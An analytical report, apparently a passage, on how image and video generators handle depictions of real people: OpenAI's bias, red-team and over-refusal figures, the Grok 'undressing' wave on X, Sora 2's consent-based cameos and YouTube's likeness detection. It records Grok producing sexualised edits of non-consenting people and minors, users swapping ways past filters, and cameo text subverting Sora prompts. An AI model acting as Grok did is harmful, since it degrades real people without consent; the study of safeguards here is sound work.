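| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| People classed as white | 90% | 67% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The new generator did better on every measure, but the gender figures seem to contradict one another. If 79% of all the people are men and 21% are women, the formula gives an entropy of 0.74, not 0.27. OpenAI probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender, so these prompts have an entropy of 0. For the overall average to be 0.27, the remaining 46% must average about 0.59, close to the entropy for the 17 men and 3 women in the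 example.

Many of the women must therefore come from prompts that produced mostly or only women, while other prompts produced mostly or only men. The overall average of one woman in five pictures hides this pattern, which is much closer to what people mean by a stereotype.

Twenty pictures are still a small sample. A generator that shows women in 10% of its plumber pictures would produce 20 men in a row about 12% of the time, and its plumbers would then count as uniformly male in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that more pictures per prompt would give better results.

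OpenAI also sets no target for the entropy, since it does not believe there is one correct mix of people. More variety is not always better, so OpenAI ran a separate check with prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expects no variation. The new generator produced the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

The two tests lead to different remedies. OpenAI can block an edit if the person classifier detects a child in the uploaded picture. But if the bias test shows that the generator draws nearly all doctors as men, there is no particular picture to block and nobody who could opt out. OpenAI planned to address this by training later models on more varied examples.

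### How many forbidden pictures get through

OpenAI tests its safeguards mainly with adversarial prompts, which people or software write to obtain forbidden pictures. For the 2025 card, it worked with outside testers, turned thousands of their attempts into an automatic test, and measured both unsafe output and wrong refusals. With filters on requests and finished pictures, the system let unsafe output through in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When ChatGPT itself could also decline requests, unsafe output fell to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on ordinary use, the full system wrongly refused 0.7% of permitted requests but let unsafe output through in 6.8% of cases.

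Over-refusal was worst for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, where context matters most. In the test built from the outside testers' attempts, the full system wrongly refused about one in five permitted requests for such imagery, compared with about one in nine for erotic imagery. A filter can usually detect that a picture is erotic, but the same mocking portrait may be bullying or a joke its subject requested.

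OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts and had a grading model judge each one ten times. By the consensus of those judgements, 685 images broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the 685 its safeguards would have caught by checking either the request or the image. It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can use tools such as web search before it generates an image.

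| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The checks' recall is clearly lower in thinking mode, yet users would have seen about the same share of forbidden pictures. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so fewer violations reached the checks. Those that remained were probably less obvious, which would explain why the checks missed a larger share of them.

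The request check and the image check mostly fail on different images, which makes them more useful together. In standard mode, the request check caught 60 of the 87 violations that the image check missed (69%), not far below the 77% it caught overall. The request check examines the user's words and the image check examines pixels, so an ambiguous request can still produce a clear picture.

The 96.1% recall depends on the accuracy of the grading model. If the grader failed to recognise a violation, the image is not among the 685 and was not counted as a miss. This is a particular problem for pictures of real people, because a grader that does not recognise a private person's face cannot distinguish a fake picture of them from a picture of an invented person.

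OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated September 8, 2026, compares two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with version 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. An unsafe picture got past the safeguards for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with version 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between these rates, so the test does not show that the new models are safer.

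Version 2.0 had a rate of about 0.9% in the April card and 1.64% in the September one. The prompts, the grading or the surrounding safeguards must have changed, so rates from different cards cannot be compared. Neither card covers over-refusal, which OpenAI measured in 2025, or repeats the tests of bias and the person classifier. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the newest card, for version 2.6, covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance.

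OpenAI has added more provenance data, meaning watermarks or metadata that show where a file came from, with each system card. It attached the industry's C2PA metadata in 2025, added an invisible watermark with version 2.0, and adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark with version 2.5. These marks mainly protect the public. A voter who can check that a photograph of a candidate is artificial may stop believing it, but a degrading picture of a schoolgirl harms her just as much when viewers know it is artificial.

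### Real people under "Other"

The September card also breaks the results down by policy area. These are the shares of prompts that ended in an unsafe picture, for five of the nine areas:

| Policy area | Sunburst | Flare | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

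The remaining areas are violence, extremism, self-harm and wrongdoing, and none is reserved for harm to real people. OpenAI explains in a note that "Other" includes religious figures, religious satire, fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, attempts to trick the safeguards, and requests based on images. A failure in the "Other" row could be a fake photograph of a real nurse in handcuffs or a joke about a prophet.

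The category is large enough that its overall rate could hide a serious problem. Sunburst and Flare received the same prompts, so their rates of 1.64% and 1.53% must differ by at least one picture, which requires more than 800 prompts. Suppose there were 900 prompts, 100 of them asking for a compromising fake of a real person, and 15 of the 900 succeeded. If 12 of those 15 were fakes of real people, the safeguards would have failed for 12% of such requests, yet the published rate would still be under 2%. The published rate would be the same if the safeguards had blocked all 100 requests for fakes of real people.

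Other harms to individuals are probably spread across the remaining rows. Nudes of an invented woman and of a classmate both count as sexual content, and a fake of a senator taking a bribe could count as political. Some rows also include few prompts. With 193 prompts for sexual content, four failures against one would produce the fourfold difference between version 2.0 and Sunburst.

The political row has a different limitation, because OpenAI evaluated the pictures one at a time. About 90% of the political prompts produced a picture that counted as safe. A picture of a very long queue outside a polling station would probably count as safe too, even though someone could post it on election day to persuade people to stay at home.

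OpenAI has published much more about one harm to individuals, child sexual abuse. In November 2026 it released a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (OpenAI, 2026), with separate sections on tests with stored data, tests in live use, and performance across demographic groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers.

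A comparable evaluation for fakes of adults would be harder to build. Sexual images of children are unacceptable regardless of consent, so testers can label them without asking anyone. But whether a picture of a woman in a bikini wrongs her may depend on her consent, which testers cannot see in the picture. They would need volunteers who supply photographs of themselves and state in advance which edits they accept. With a few hundred, OpenAI could measure how often its generator makes edits that the volunteers had ruled out.

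## Grok: banning sexual images of real people while allowing invented ones

The rules for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, depend on whether the person in a sexual image is real. The image itself often does not show this, and it does not show whether a real person consented. In August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let users generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. The company now prohibits sexual images of real people, but its policy does not mention invented adults, so a user may ask for a nude of an invented woman but not of a colleague.

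### The wave on X

Grok also has a public account on X, a social network with the same owner. Anyone can mention the account under a post, and it replies publicly. In December 2025 xAI gave all users image generation and editing, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). From then on, a stranger could reply to a woman's holiday photo with a short request, and Grok would post an edited copy in which she wore less. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, points out that users did not have to circumvent any safeguard.

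Requests grew through December and jumped on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok's account posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

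Several researchers measured how many of the pictures were sexual. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected 20,000 for *Grok Unleashed* (2026), the first large analysis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 at random. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's output, which Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

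| Who measured | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% of posts |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or coated in suggestive fluid | 65% of 20,000 images |
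| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | A sexually suggestive or "nudifying" image | About 6,700 an hour |

Bouchaud had one of Google's Gemini models label each picture and confirmed the shares by checking 100 himself. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the pictures showed a woman dressed that way. The New York Times used two other models on 525,000 pictures, mostly from the following week, and journalists checked a selection by hand. It found that 41% were sexualised images of women, which is close to Bouchaud's figure although the two teams used different tools and definitions. At that rate, the full set of 4.4 million images would include about 1.8 million sexualised images of women. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

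The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made just over 3 million sexualised images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center found 12,995 such images in a random sample of 20,000 and scaled that share up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made. A sample of that size gives the share to within one percentage point, so the total depends much more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. The definition covers anyone in swimwear, including a user who asked for a beach picture of herself.

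The figures for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Because the count was so small, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud reported that 2% of his pictures showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this group includes 18-year-olds, and most of the people in it were not in minimal attire. He checked the group by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or very young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. Even 0.15% of 4.6 million pictures would be about 7,000.

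All these studies classified finished pictures, so none could establish how many showed real people who had not consented. The best evidence on that comes from Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. This evidence is indirect because the collection includes ordinary questions to the chatbot as well as requests for pictures. Bouchaud also found that Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the pictures, and concluded that most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers.

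He also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the pictures. X's later restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing did not address that material.

### Two restrictions and what they left open

On January 8, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. Payment helps the company identify the user, but not the person in the photo. According to AI Forensics, paying users' share of the pictures rose from 22% to nearly 100%. Virginia later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

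X announced the ban on January 14 in a two-part statement, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal, so this protection depended on where the user was.

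AI Forensics found that by January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the account's pictures showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The limit to paying users could have cut the number of pictures without changing this share, so xAI had probably begun to filter requests before X announced the ban. But Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Users could still make sexual pictures there in private, where outside researchers cannot count them.

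Reuters tested the chatbot with a method close to the one that a fair evaluation of fakes of adults would need. Six men and three women on its staff submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, so everyone depicted had agreed. They then told Grok the opposite. The pictures supposedly showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and in some cases the reporters described the person as a victim of abuse. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

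| | January 14 to 16 | January 27 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Grok made a sexualised image | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 17 of the 45 cases, the user had also told Grok that the picture was meant to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and with so few requests the decline between the two rounds could well be chance. The test is still strong evidence that these failures did not come from difficulty recognising real people, because the users had told Grok that the people were real and had not agreed.

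In some of the cases where Grok did not comply, it returned pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. Replacing the real person with an apparently invented one closely matches the distinction in xAI's rules. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 98 cases.

Later reports found further gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* called the safeguards "flimsy". In June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED found that sexualised fakes of famous women were still available on Grok. One video on X showed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. In January, she had sued xAI over earlier deepfakes. Famous women should be the easiest to protect, since a system can check for their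 names and compare their faces with published photographs.

### How a system could know that a person is real

Under xAI's rules, a novelist may generate a photorealistic nude of an invented adult character from a written description. If a man made the same picture from a photo of his neighbour, it would be a serious abuse. The two files could be identical, so no check of the finished picture can distinguish them, and a system needs other evidence of where the face came from. This problem doesn't arise with children, because xAI prohibits sexual images of them whether they are real or invented.

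An uploaded photo is the best available evidence that a request involves a real person. A system can't always tell a photo of a person from a face that another model invented, but it can treat every photorealistic person in an upload as real. This default restricts users little, since someone who wants an erotic picture of an invented character can start from a text description. It would have prevented most of the wave on X, because those requests were largely to alter photos that people had posted. OpenAI's person classifier recognised 99% of the uploads that showed a photorealistic person. At that rate, about 18,000 of 1.8 million such edits would still have got through.

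X had an even better signal, because it knew whether the account requesting an edit had posted the photo. It could have let only the original poster request edits. Having posted a photo is imperfect evidence of consent, since people also post photos of their friends, but few other image services have anything like it. In Bouchaud's examples, users who appeared to be teenagers posted photos of themselves and asked for harmless edits, such as being shown as a ballerina. Strangers then asked Grok for degrading and sexual versions of the same photos, which the original posters had not consented to, and Grok complied.

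When there is no photo, a name helps identify requests for sexual images of real people, but mainly well-known people, whom the model can already draw. If the user names a private person, the model probably wasn't trained on pictures of her, so it will draw a stranger. The image could still damage her reputation, because classmates who receive a nude with her name under it may believe that it shows her, especially if the stranger has the same hair. Blocking every full name would not work well, because fictional characters have names too.

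**A face match** compares the generated face with a database of reference photos. A database of celebrities would have helped little on X, because Gemini recognised no public figure in 94% of Bouchaud's pictures. Adding private people would mean storing biometric data on all of them.

A larger database would also make it harder to allow invented people. Suppose the software wrongly matches an invented face to a given real person once in a million comparisons. With 10,000 celebrities in the database, it would wrongly block about 1% of invented faces. With 10 million people, each invented face would match ten real people on average, and fewer than one face in 20,000 would pass, which would in effect ban pictures of invented people.

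These false matches arise partly from technical faults and partly because many people look alike. If one person in a million resembles an invented face closely enough for friends to confuse the two, the face has about 8,000 doubles worldwide. In most cases no double will see the picture. If one does, and her colleagues believe it shows her, she suffers much the same harm as the victim of a deliberate fake, even though the user had never heard of her.

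Blocking an invented image in advance because it might resemble someone somewhere would make little sense. Removing it when a woman complains that it looks like her makes more sense, because her complaint identifies a resemblance that the system had no information about. Some complaints will be false or based on a resemblance that nobody else sees, but deleting an invented nude by mistake does little harm. The same policy would be much riskier for satire, because politicians could use it to remove pictures they merely dislike.

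A description can be enough to identify someone. If a user describes a village's only midwife down to the tattoo on her wrist, people in the village may recognise her from a picture even if it shows a different face. Language models are good at understanding a phrase such as "my boss" in a request, but a user who wants to hide the connection to a real person can leave it out.

A company can avoid the problem entirely by prohibiting sexual images of all adults. Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products this way to prevent non-consensual images. The objection is that such a ban also blocks harmless erotic art and fiction, which adults may reasonably want. Joanne Jang of OpenAI warned against giving too much weight to harms that a company only imagines, but after January 2026 this harm was no longer hypothetical. A narrower option would be to allow sexual images only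 of drawn or painted characters, which can't pass for photographs but can still humiliate someone recognisable.

### The policy before and after

xAI changed its written position between two versions of its rules. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on January 2, 2025, almost a year before the wave. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on August 14, 2026, after the company changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

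| | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults | No "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" | Keeps this clause and adds a ban on undressing or "nudifying" real persons, or otherwise showing them in an intimate or sexual context |
| Place of the rule | A separate item in the list of illegal activities | Part of the rule against violating a person's privacy or right to publicity |
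| Impersonation | No specific clause | Ban on deceptively impersonating a real person |
| Invented adults | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Children | Ban on sexualising or exploiting them | Ban on sexualising or exploiting them |

The new clause covers much more than the old one. Few people would call a bikini picture pornographic, so many of the January images fell outside the old wording, although its general ban on violating privacy might have applied. The new phrase "intimate or sexual context" clearly covers most of them. Other cases are less clear, such as AI Forensics' example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which she may find as degrading as a nude. This is arguably "undressing", but the policy does not define the word.

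The 2025 version's ban on depicting a "person" in a pornographic manner could conceivably have covered a nude of an imaginary woman. The current version lists the ban as an example of violating someone's privacy or right to publicity. An imaginary woman has neither, so sexual images of invented adults are permitted by omission. The policy has no clause specifically on hateful content or elections, although its bans on pro-terrorist activities and fabricated evidence could cover some propaganda.

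The rules are less clear when a real person consents. The clause on undressing makes no exception for consent, although a consenting subject could argue that nobody has violated her privacy. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), a help page from May, prohibits intimate images of an "identifiable individual" made without that person's consent. An adult performer who made a synthetic nude of herself would seem to break the first rule but not the second.

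According to the help page, the person depicted or an authorised representative can report an image without an account, and xAI promises to remove a violating image within 48 hours, the deadline in the US Take It Down Act. The complaint form relies on the chat, image or public link that contains the picture. A woman whose colleague made a nude image of her in a private chat can't supply any of these, and she may not know the picture exists.

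### xAI's defence

The company has mostly blamed its users. X's first official response, on January 3, warned users that requesting illegal content could lead to suspension and legal consequences but did not apologize for what Grok could do, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026). In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that this was the company's first lawsuit against a user.

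In November the company gave a fuller account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. It said the people who made such material had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that offenders should face prosecution. It also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections, which are meant to refuse all requests for explicit images of minors or real people.

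This defence has some merit. Deliberately making sexual images of a child is a crime whatever the tool, and after January users did trade methods for defeating Grok's filters. But the defence does not fit the original wave, when ordinary requests were enough, or the Reuters test, in which reporters explicitly told Grok that the subjects had not consented. Virginia's lawsuit also cites Grok's published system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" as proof that someone is underage.

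To hold users responsible, the authorities must also be able to find them. xAI reports suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to Harrison Dupré, the center has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of the company's reports useless.

### Investigations and lawsuits

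Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia followed a day later, though Indonesia has since lifted its block. India gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content, and Fortune (2026) reported that the deadline passed without a public update. France and California also opened investigations.

The British media regulator Ofcom began its case on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on October 14, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's handling of illegal content and complaints. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography without proving their age, but X had since changed its system, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Before ruling that X broke the law, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. Ofcom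 has weaker powers over Grok's separate app. It has warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The European Commission opened its investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had reached no decision by December 3, the week the EU's separate ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. AI Forensics argues more narrowly that the Act covers Grok on X but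 not Grok's own website and apps, where users could make more explicit pictures.

Virginia and Oregon filed the newest lawsuits on November 23, and both are still pending. Women and girls whose images users altered, including St. Clair and three teenagers in Tennessee, have also sued. The two states rely on consumer protection law instead. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. The state does not need a victim who knows about her picture and is willing to sue, because the alleged wrong is the deception of consumers.

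## Sora 2 and YouTube: matching faces to people who have registered

Users could ask Grok to undress a stranger in a photo without involving her. OpenAI took the opposite approach with Sora 2, a model that generates short videos with sound from written requests. It released the model on September 30, 2025, along with an app for sharing videos and remixing other people's. People had to register their own face and voice before they could appear in a video. YouTube also registers faces, but it uses them to search new uploads so that enrolled people can find fakes of themselves and request their removal.

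### Enrolling in Sora 2

A user enrolled by making a recording in the app, which is a form of verified consent. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), people had to follow a series of instructions, which made it harder to register somebody else. Willison (2025), a software developer who enrolled himself, writes that the app had him read out a sequence of numbers. If the app changes the numbers each time, a stranger who has collected photos and old clips of a woman still has no recording of her reading them.

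OpenAI called the registered likeness a cameo and later renamed it a character. Cameo, a celebrity-video app, had sued over the word, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*.

The owner of a cameo decided who could use it. Berklee Online's *What OpenAI's Sora 2 Means for Musicians* (2025) lists three settings for a person's likeness: only the owner, the owner's followers, or all users. Users could also register pets and invented characters. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists four settings for these: only me, people I approve, mutuals (accounts that follow each other) and everyone.

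The app notified owners when somebody else put them in a video. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that owners could see every video containing their likeness, including other users' drafts, and could delete or report it. This deals with one of Smuha's objections to relying on individuals, since the person depicted did not have to discover the fake first. Owners could also revoke access to their likeness at any time, but this could not remove copies that someone had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

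At launch, OpenAI tried to keep people out of Sora 2's videos unless they had enrolled. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the model would not make videos of public figures from a text prompt and would not transform existing videos. OpenAI also restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person and blocked generated videos that included real people who had not enrolled. Under these rules, a living celebrity did not have to do anything to stay out of Sora 2, whereas ChatGPT's image generator could draw her until she opted out.

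The restriction on photos applied whether or not the people shown were willing, so OpenAI did not have to make difficult judgements about who was in a picture or whether they minded. It also meant that a couple could not animate their own wedding photo.

### Photos of friends and family

OpenAI relaxed the restriction on March 23, 2026. It announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could make videos from photos of other people after attesting that they had the rights to the photo and that everyone in it had consented. For the people in these photos, OpenAI now relied on the user's attestation instead of verified consent.

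| | Registered character | Uploaded photo of someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of consent | A recording by the person depicted | A statement by the uploader |
| Limits on the video | Extra safeguards | Stricter safeguards than for characters |
| Can the person depicted see the videos? | Yes, including drafts | OpenAI announced no such feature |
| Can the person withdraw? | Yes, at any time | Only by reporting a video they find |

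The argument for the change is that most people in family albums will never install an app and read out numbers. Attestation lets a woman animate a picture of her father, who is happy about it but cannot use a smartphone. The argument against it is that a man who wants a humiliating video of his former girlfriend can make the same statement falsely. OpenAI would then have a clear ground for closing his account, but only once somebody discovered the lie.

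OpenAI compensated for weaker evidence of consent by limiting content more tightly. If the company cannot check whether people consented, it can at least allow only videos that would do little damage if they hadn't. It set even stricter limits for pictures of children and young-looking people, and it put a watermark on every shared video made from a photo of a person.

The arrangement lasted about five weeks. On March 24, the day after the announcement, Disney commented on OpenAI's decision to leave the video business, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). The Sora website and app closed on April 26. OpenAI set September 24 as the end date for the API, which developers used to access the model. Disney attributed the closure to a shift in OpenAI's priorities, so the closure is not evidence that either form of consent had failed.

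OpenAI promised in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to permanently delete all data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export period. That is good for anyone uneasy about leaving their face and voice with OpenAI. But character owners also lost the screen where they could find and delete videos of themselves, while copies on other sites remained.

### What OpenAI's tests covered

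OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of adversarial prompts that outside testers and its own staff helped gather. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, built to comply with requests, and graded the resulting videos. It then measured what share of the unsafe videos its filters caught and what share of the harmless ones they allowed. The filters scanned video frames, captions and audio transcripts.

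| Category | Unsafe output blocked | Benign output allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

Out of 1,000 unsafe sexual videos, the filters would miss 16 if the videos used a real person's likeness and about 40 if they did not. They also blocked fewer harmless videos in the likeness category. A stricter threshold usually catches more violations but also blocks more harmless videos, so strictness alone cannot explain why the likeness category did better on both measures. The additional classifiers OpenAI applied to videos of real people may have helped, and the two sets of prompts may have differed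 in difficulty.

The table has a separate row for real people's likenesses only under sexual content. It has no row for fraud, defamation or ridicule, such as fake videos of a real doctor selling fake pills, a councillor taking a bribe or a colleague wetting himself at a party. OpenAI's rules for Sora banned all three, and the company described classifiers meant to stop certain fraudulent uses of real people, but it published no results for those classifiers. Some of the violent or political test videos may have shown real people, but the table doesn't report their results separately.

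The table also does not show how often Sora 2 blocked the likenesses of people who had not enrolled. A pleasant video of a woman walking her dog would count as benign in every category, even if she had never enrolled and the video therefore broke OpenAI's central rule.

In the row on political persuasion, about 45 of every 1,000 unsafe videos would have got through. Consent is irrelevant to this category because a fake crowd cheering a candidate may contain no real person.

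### Agreeing to be used, but not to each video

A permission level determines who may use a likeness, but not what they may do with it. Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission* recounts how the boxer and influencer Jake Paul opened his cameo to the public. Users made so many clips of him in absurd situations that he jokingly threatened to sue them. He then announced that he was an investor in OpenAI and celebrated more than a billion views in six days. Paul profited from the attention, but a schoolteacher who chose the same setting would have had no fame or investment to benefit from such clips.

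OpenAI added finer controls soon after launch. According to 9to5Mac, owners could write restrictions such as "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" or ban a particular word. By March 2026 they could also turn on a stricter mode that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. These controls were optional, so owners who left the settings alone had less protection, and a written restriction helped only against abuse the owner had thought of.

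It is unclear how reliably Sora followed the written instructions. Willison reports that the developer Theo Browne had noticed that the text in a user's cameo preferences could subvert a video's prompt, apparently because Sora joined the two together. If OpenAI handled restrictions in the same way, they were instructions that the model could fail to follow, not a separate check on the finished video.

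### Performers and the dead

The block on public figures also worked only if the system could identify the person. This is difficult with actors because people know them through their roles. A request for a bald chemistry teacher cooking drugs in a camper van contains no name, but many viewers would expect the face of Bryan Cranston, who played such a character in *Breaking Bad*. Cranston publicly raised concerns about Sora 2, and OpenAI strengthened its rules and safeguards after he and others criticised it, according to Rosenberg. Performers therefore still had to watch the system and complain, even with an opt-in policy.

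OpenAI's rule also made an exception for dead celebrities, who cannot record themselves or revoke permission. Users flooded the app with videos of historical figures, including many disrespectful ones of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI and King's estate then announced that representatives of historical figures could ask the company not to use their likenesses. NPR notes that OpenAI restricted videos of King and the children's television host Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

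Requiring enrolment would permanently rule out all depictions of the dead, including Churchill in a history lesson, so they need a different rule. Letting estates opt out is a reasonable candidate, although Rosenberg objects that, like other opt-outs, it leaves those affected to search for misuse. It is also unclear whose consent an estate gives, since a video can embarrass King's children but no longer King himself. His heirs' permission also does not correct the mistake if a class comes away believing he gave a speech he never gave.

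The March 2026 attestation was just as poor a fit for photos of dead people. A user who wanted to animate a photo of his late grandmother had to state that the people in it had consented, which was untrue unless she had agreed while she was alive.

### Searching YouTube for enrolled faces

Sora's rules applied only to videos made with Sora. YouTube receives videos made with any generator, including ones with no rules on likeness, and cannot ask for consent before someone makes them. Its likeness detection therefore starts after upload.

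The two systems also treat people who never enroll differently. OpenAI's rules prohibited using Sora 2 to depict them, while YouTube does not look for fakes of them.

YouTube developed the tool with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and opened it in stages. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) gives the dates of those stages up to May.

| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| October 21, 2025 | Creators in the Partner Program, who earn money on YouTube |
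| March 10, 2026 | A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 21, 2026 | Entertainers, through their agents and managers |
| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 and over, in countries where the tool is available |
| December 2026 | Anyone with a YouTube account, through the mobile app |

In the last step, YouTube opened its deepfake detection to anyone with an account, according to Bell (2026), *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*. Entertainers do not need their own channel, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*.

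To enrol, a person agrees to biometric processing, submits a government-issued ID and records a short video of their face. YouTube warns that the check can take up to five days. It builds a template, a mathematical description of the face, from the recording and the creator's own uploads. The software searches every new upload once for faces that match an enrolled template. It does not search older videos, so it misses any fake posted before its victim enrolled.

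Possible fakes then appear in a list. For each one, the enrolled person can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online. YouTube can reject a removal request. According to PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* (2026), the factors YouTube considers include how realistic the video is, whether the uploader disclosed that it is synthetic, whether it is parody, and whether it shows a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. Relatives can complain on behalf of someone who has died, but they cannot enroll that person in the automatic search, because enrollment requires people to film themselves.

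Since August 2026, a complaint can also be a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) lists the uploader's grounds for dispute: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, it contains no AI alteration, or the person does not appear in it.

Labelling a video as AI-generated does not prevent a claim, because informing viewers does not mean the person shown gave permission. Here YouTube separates harm to identifiable people from harm to society.

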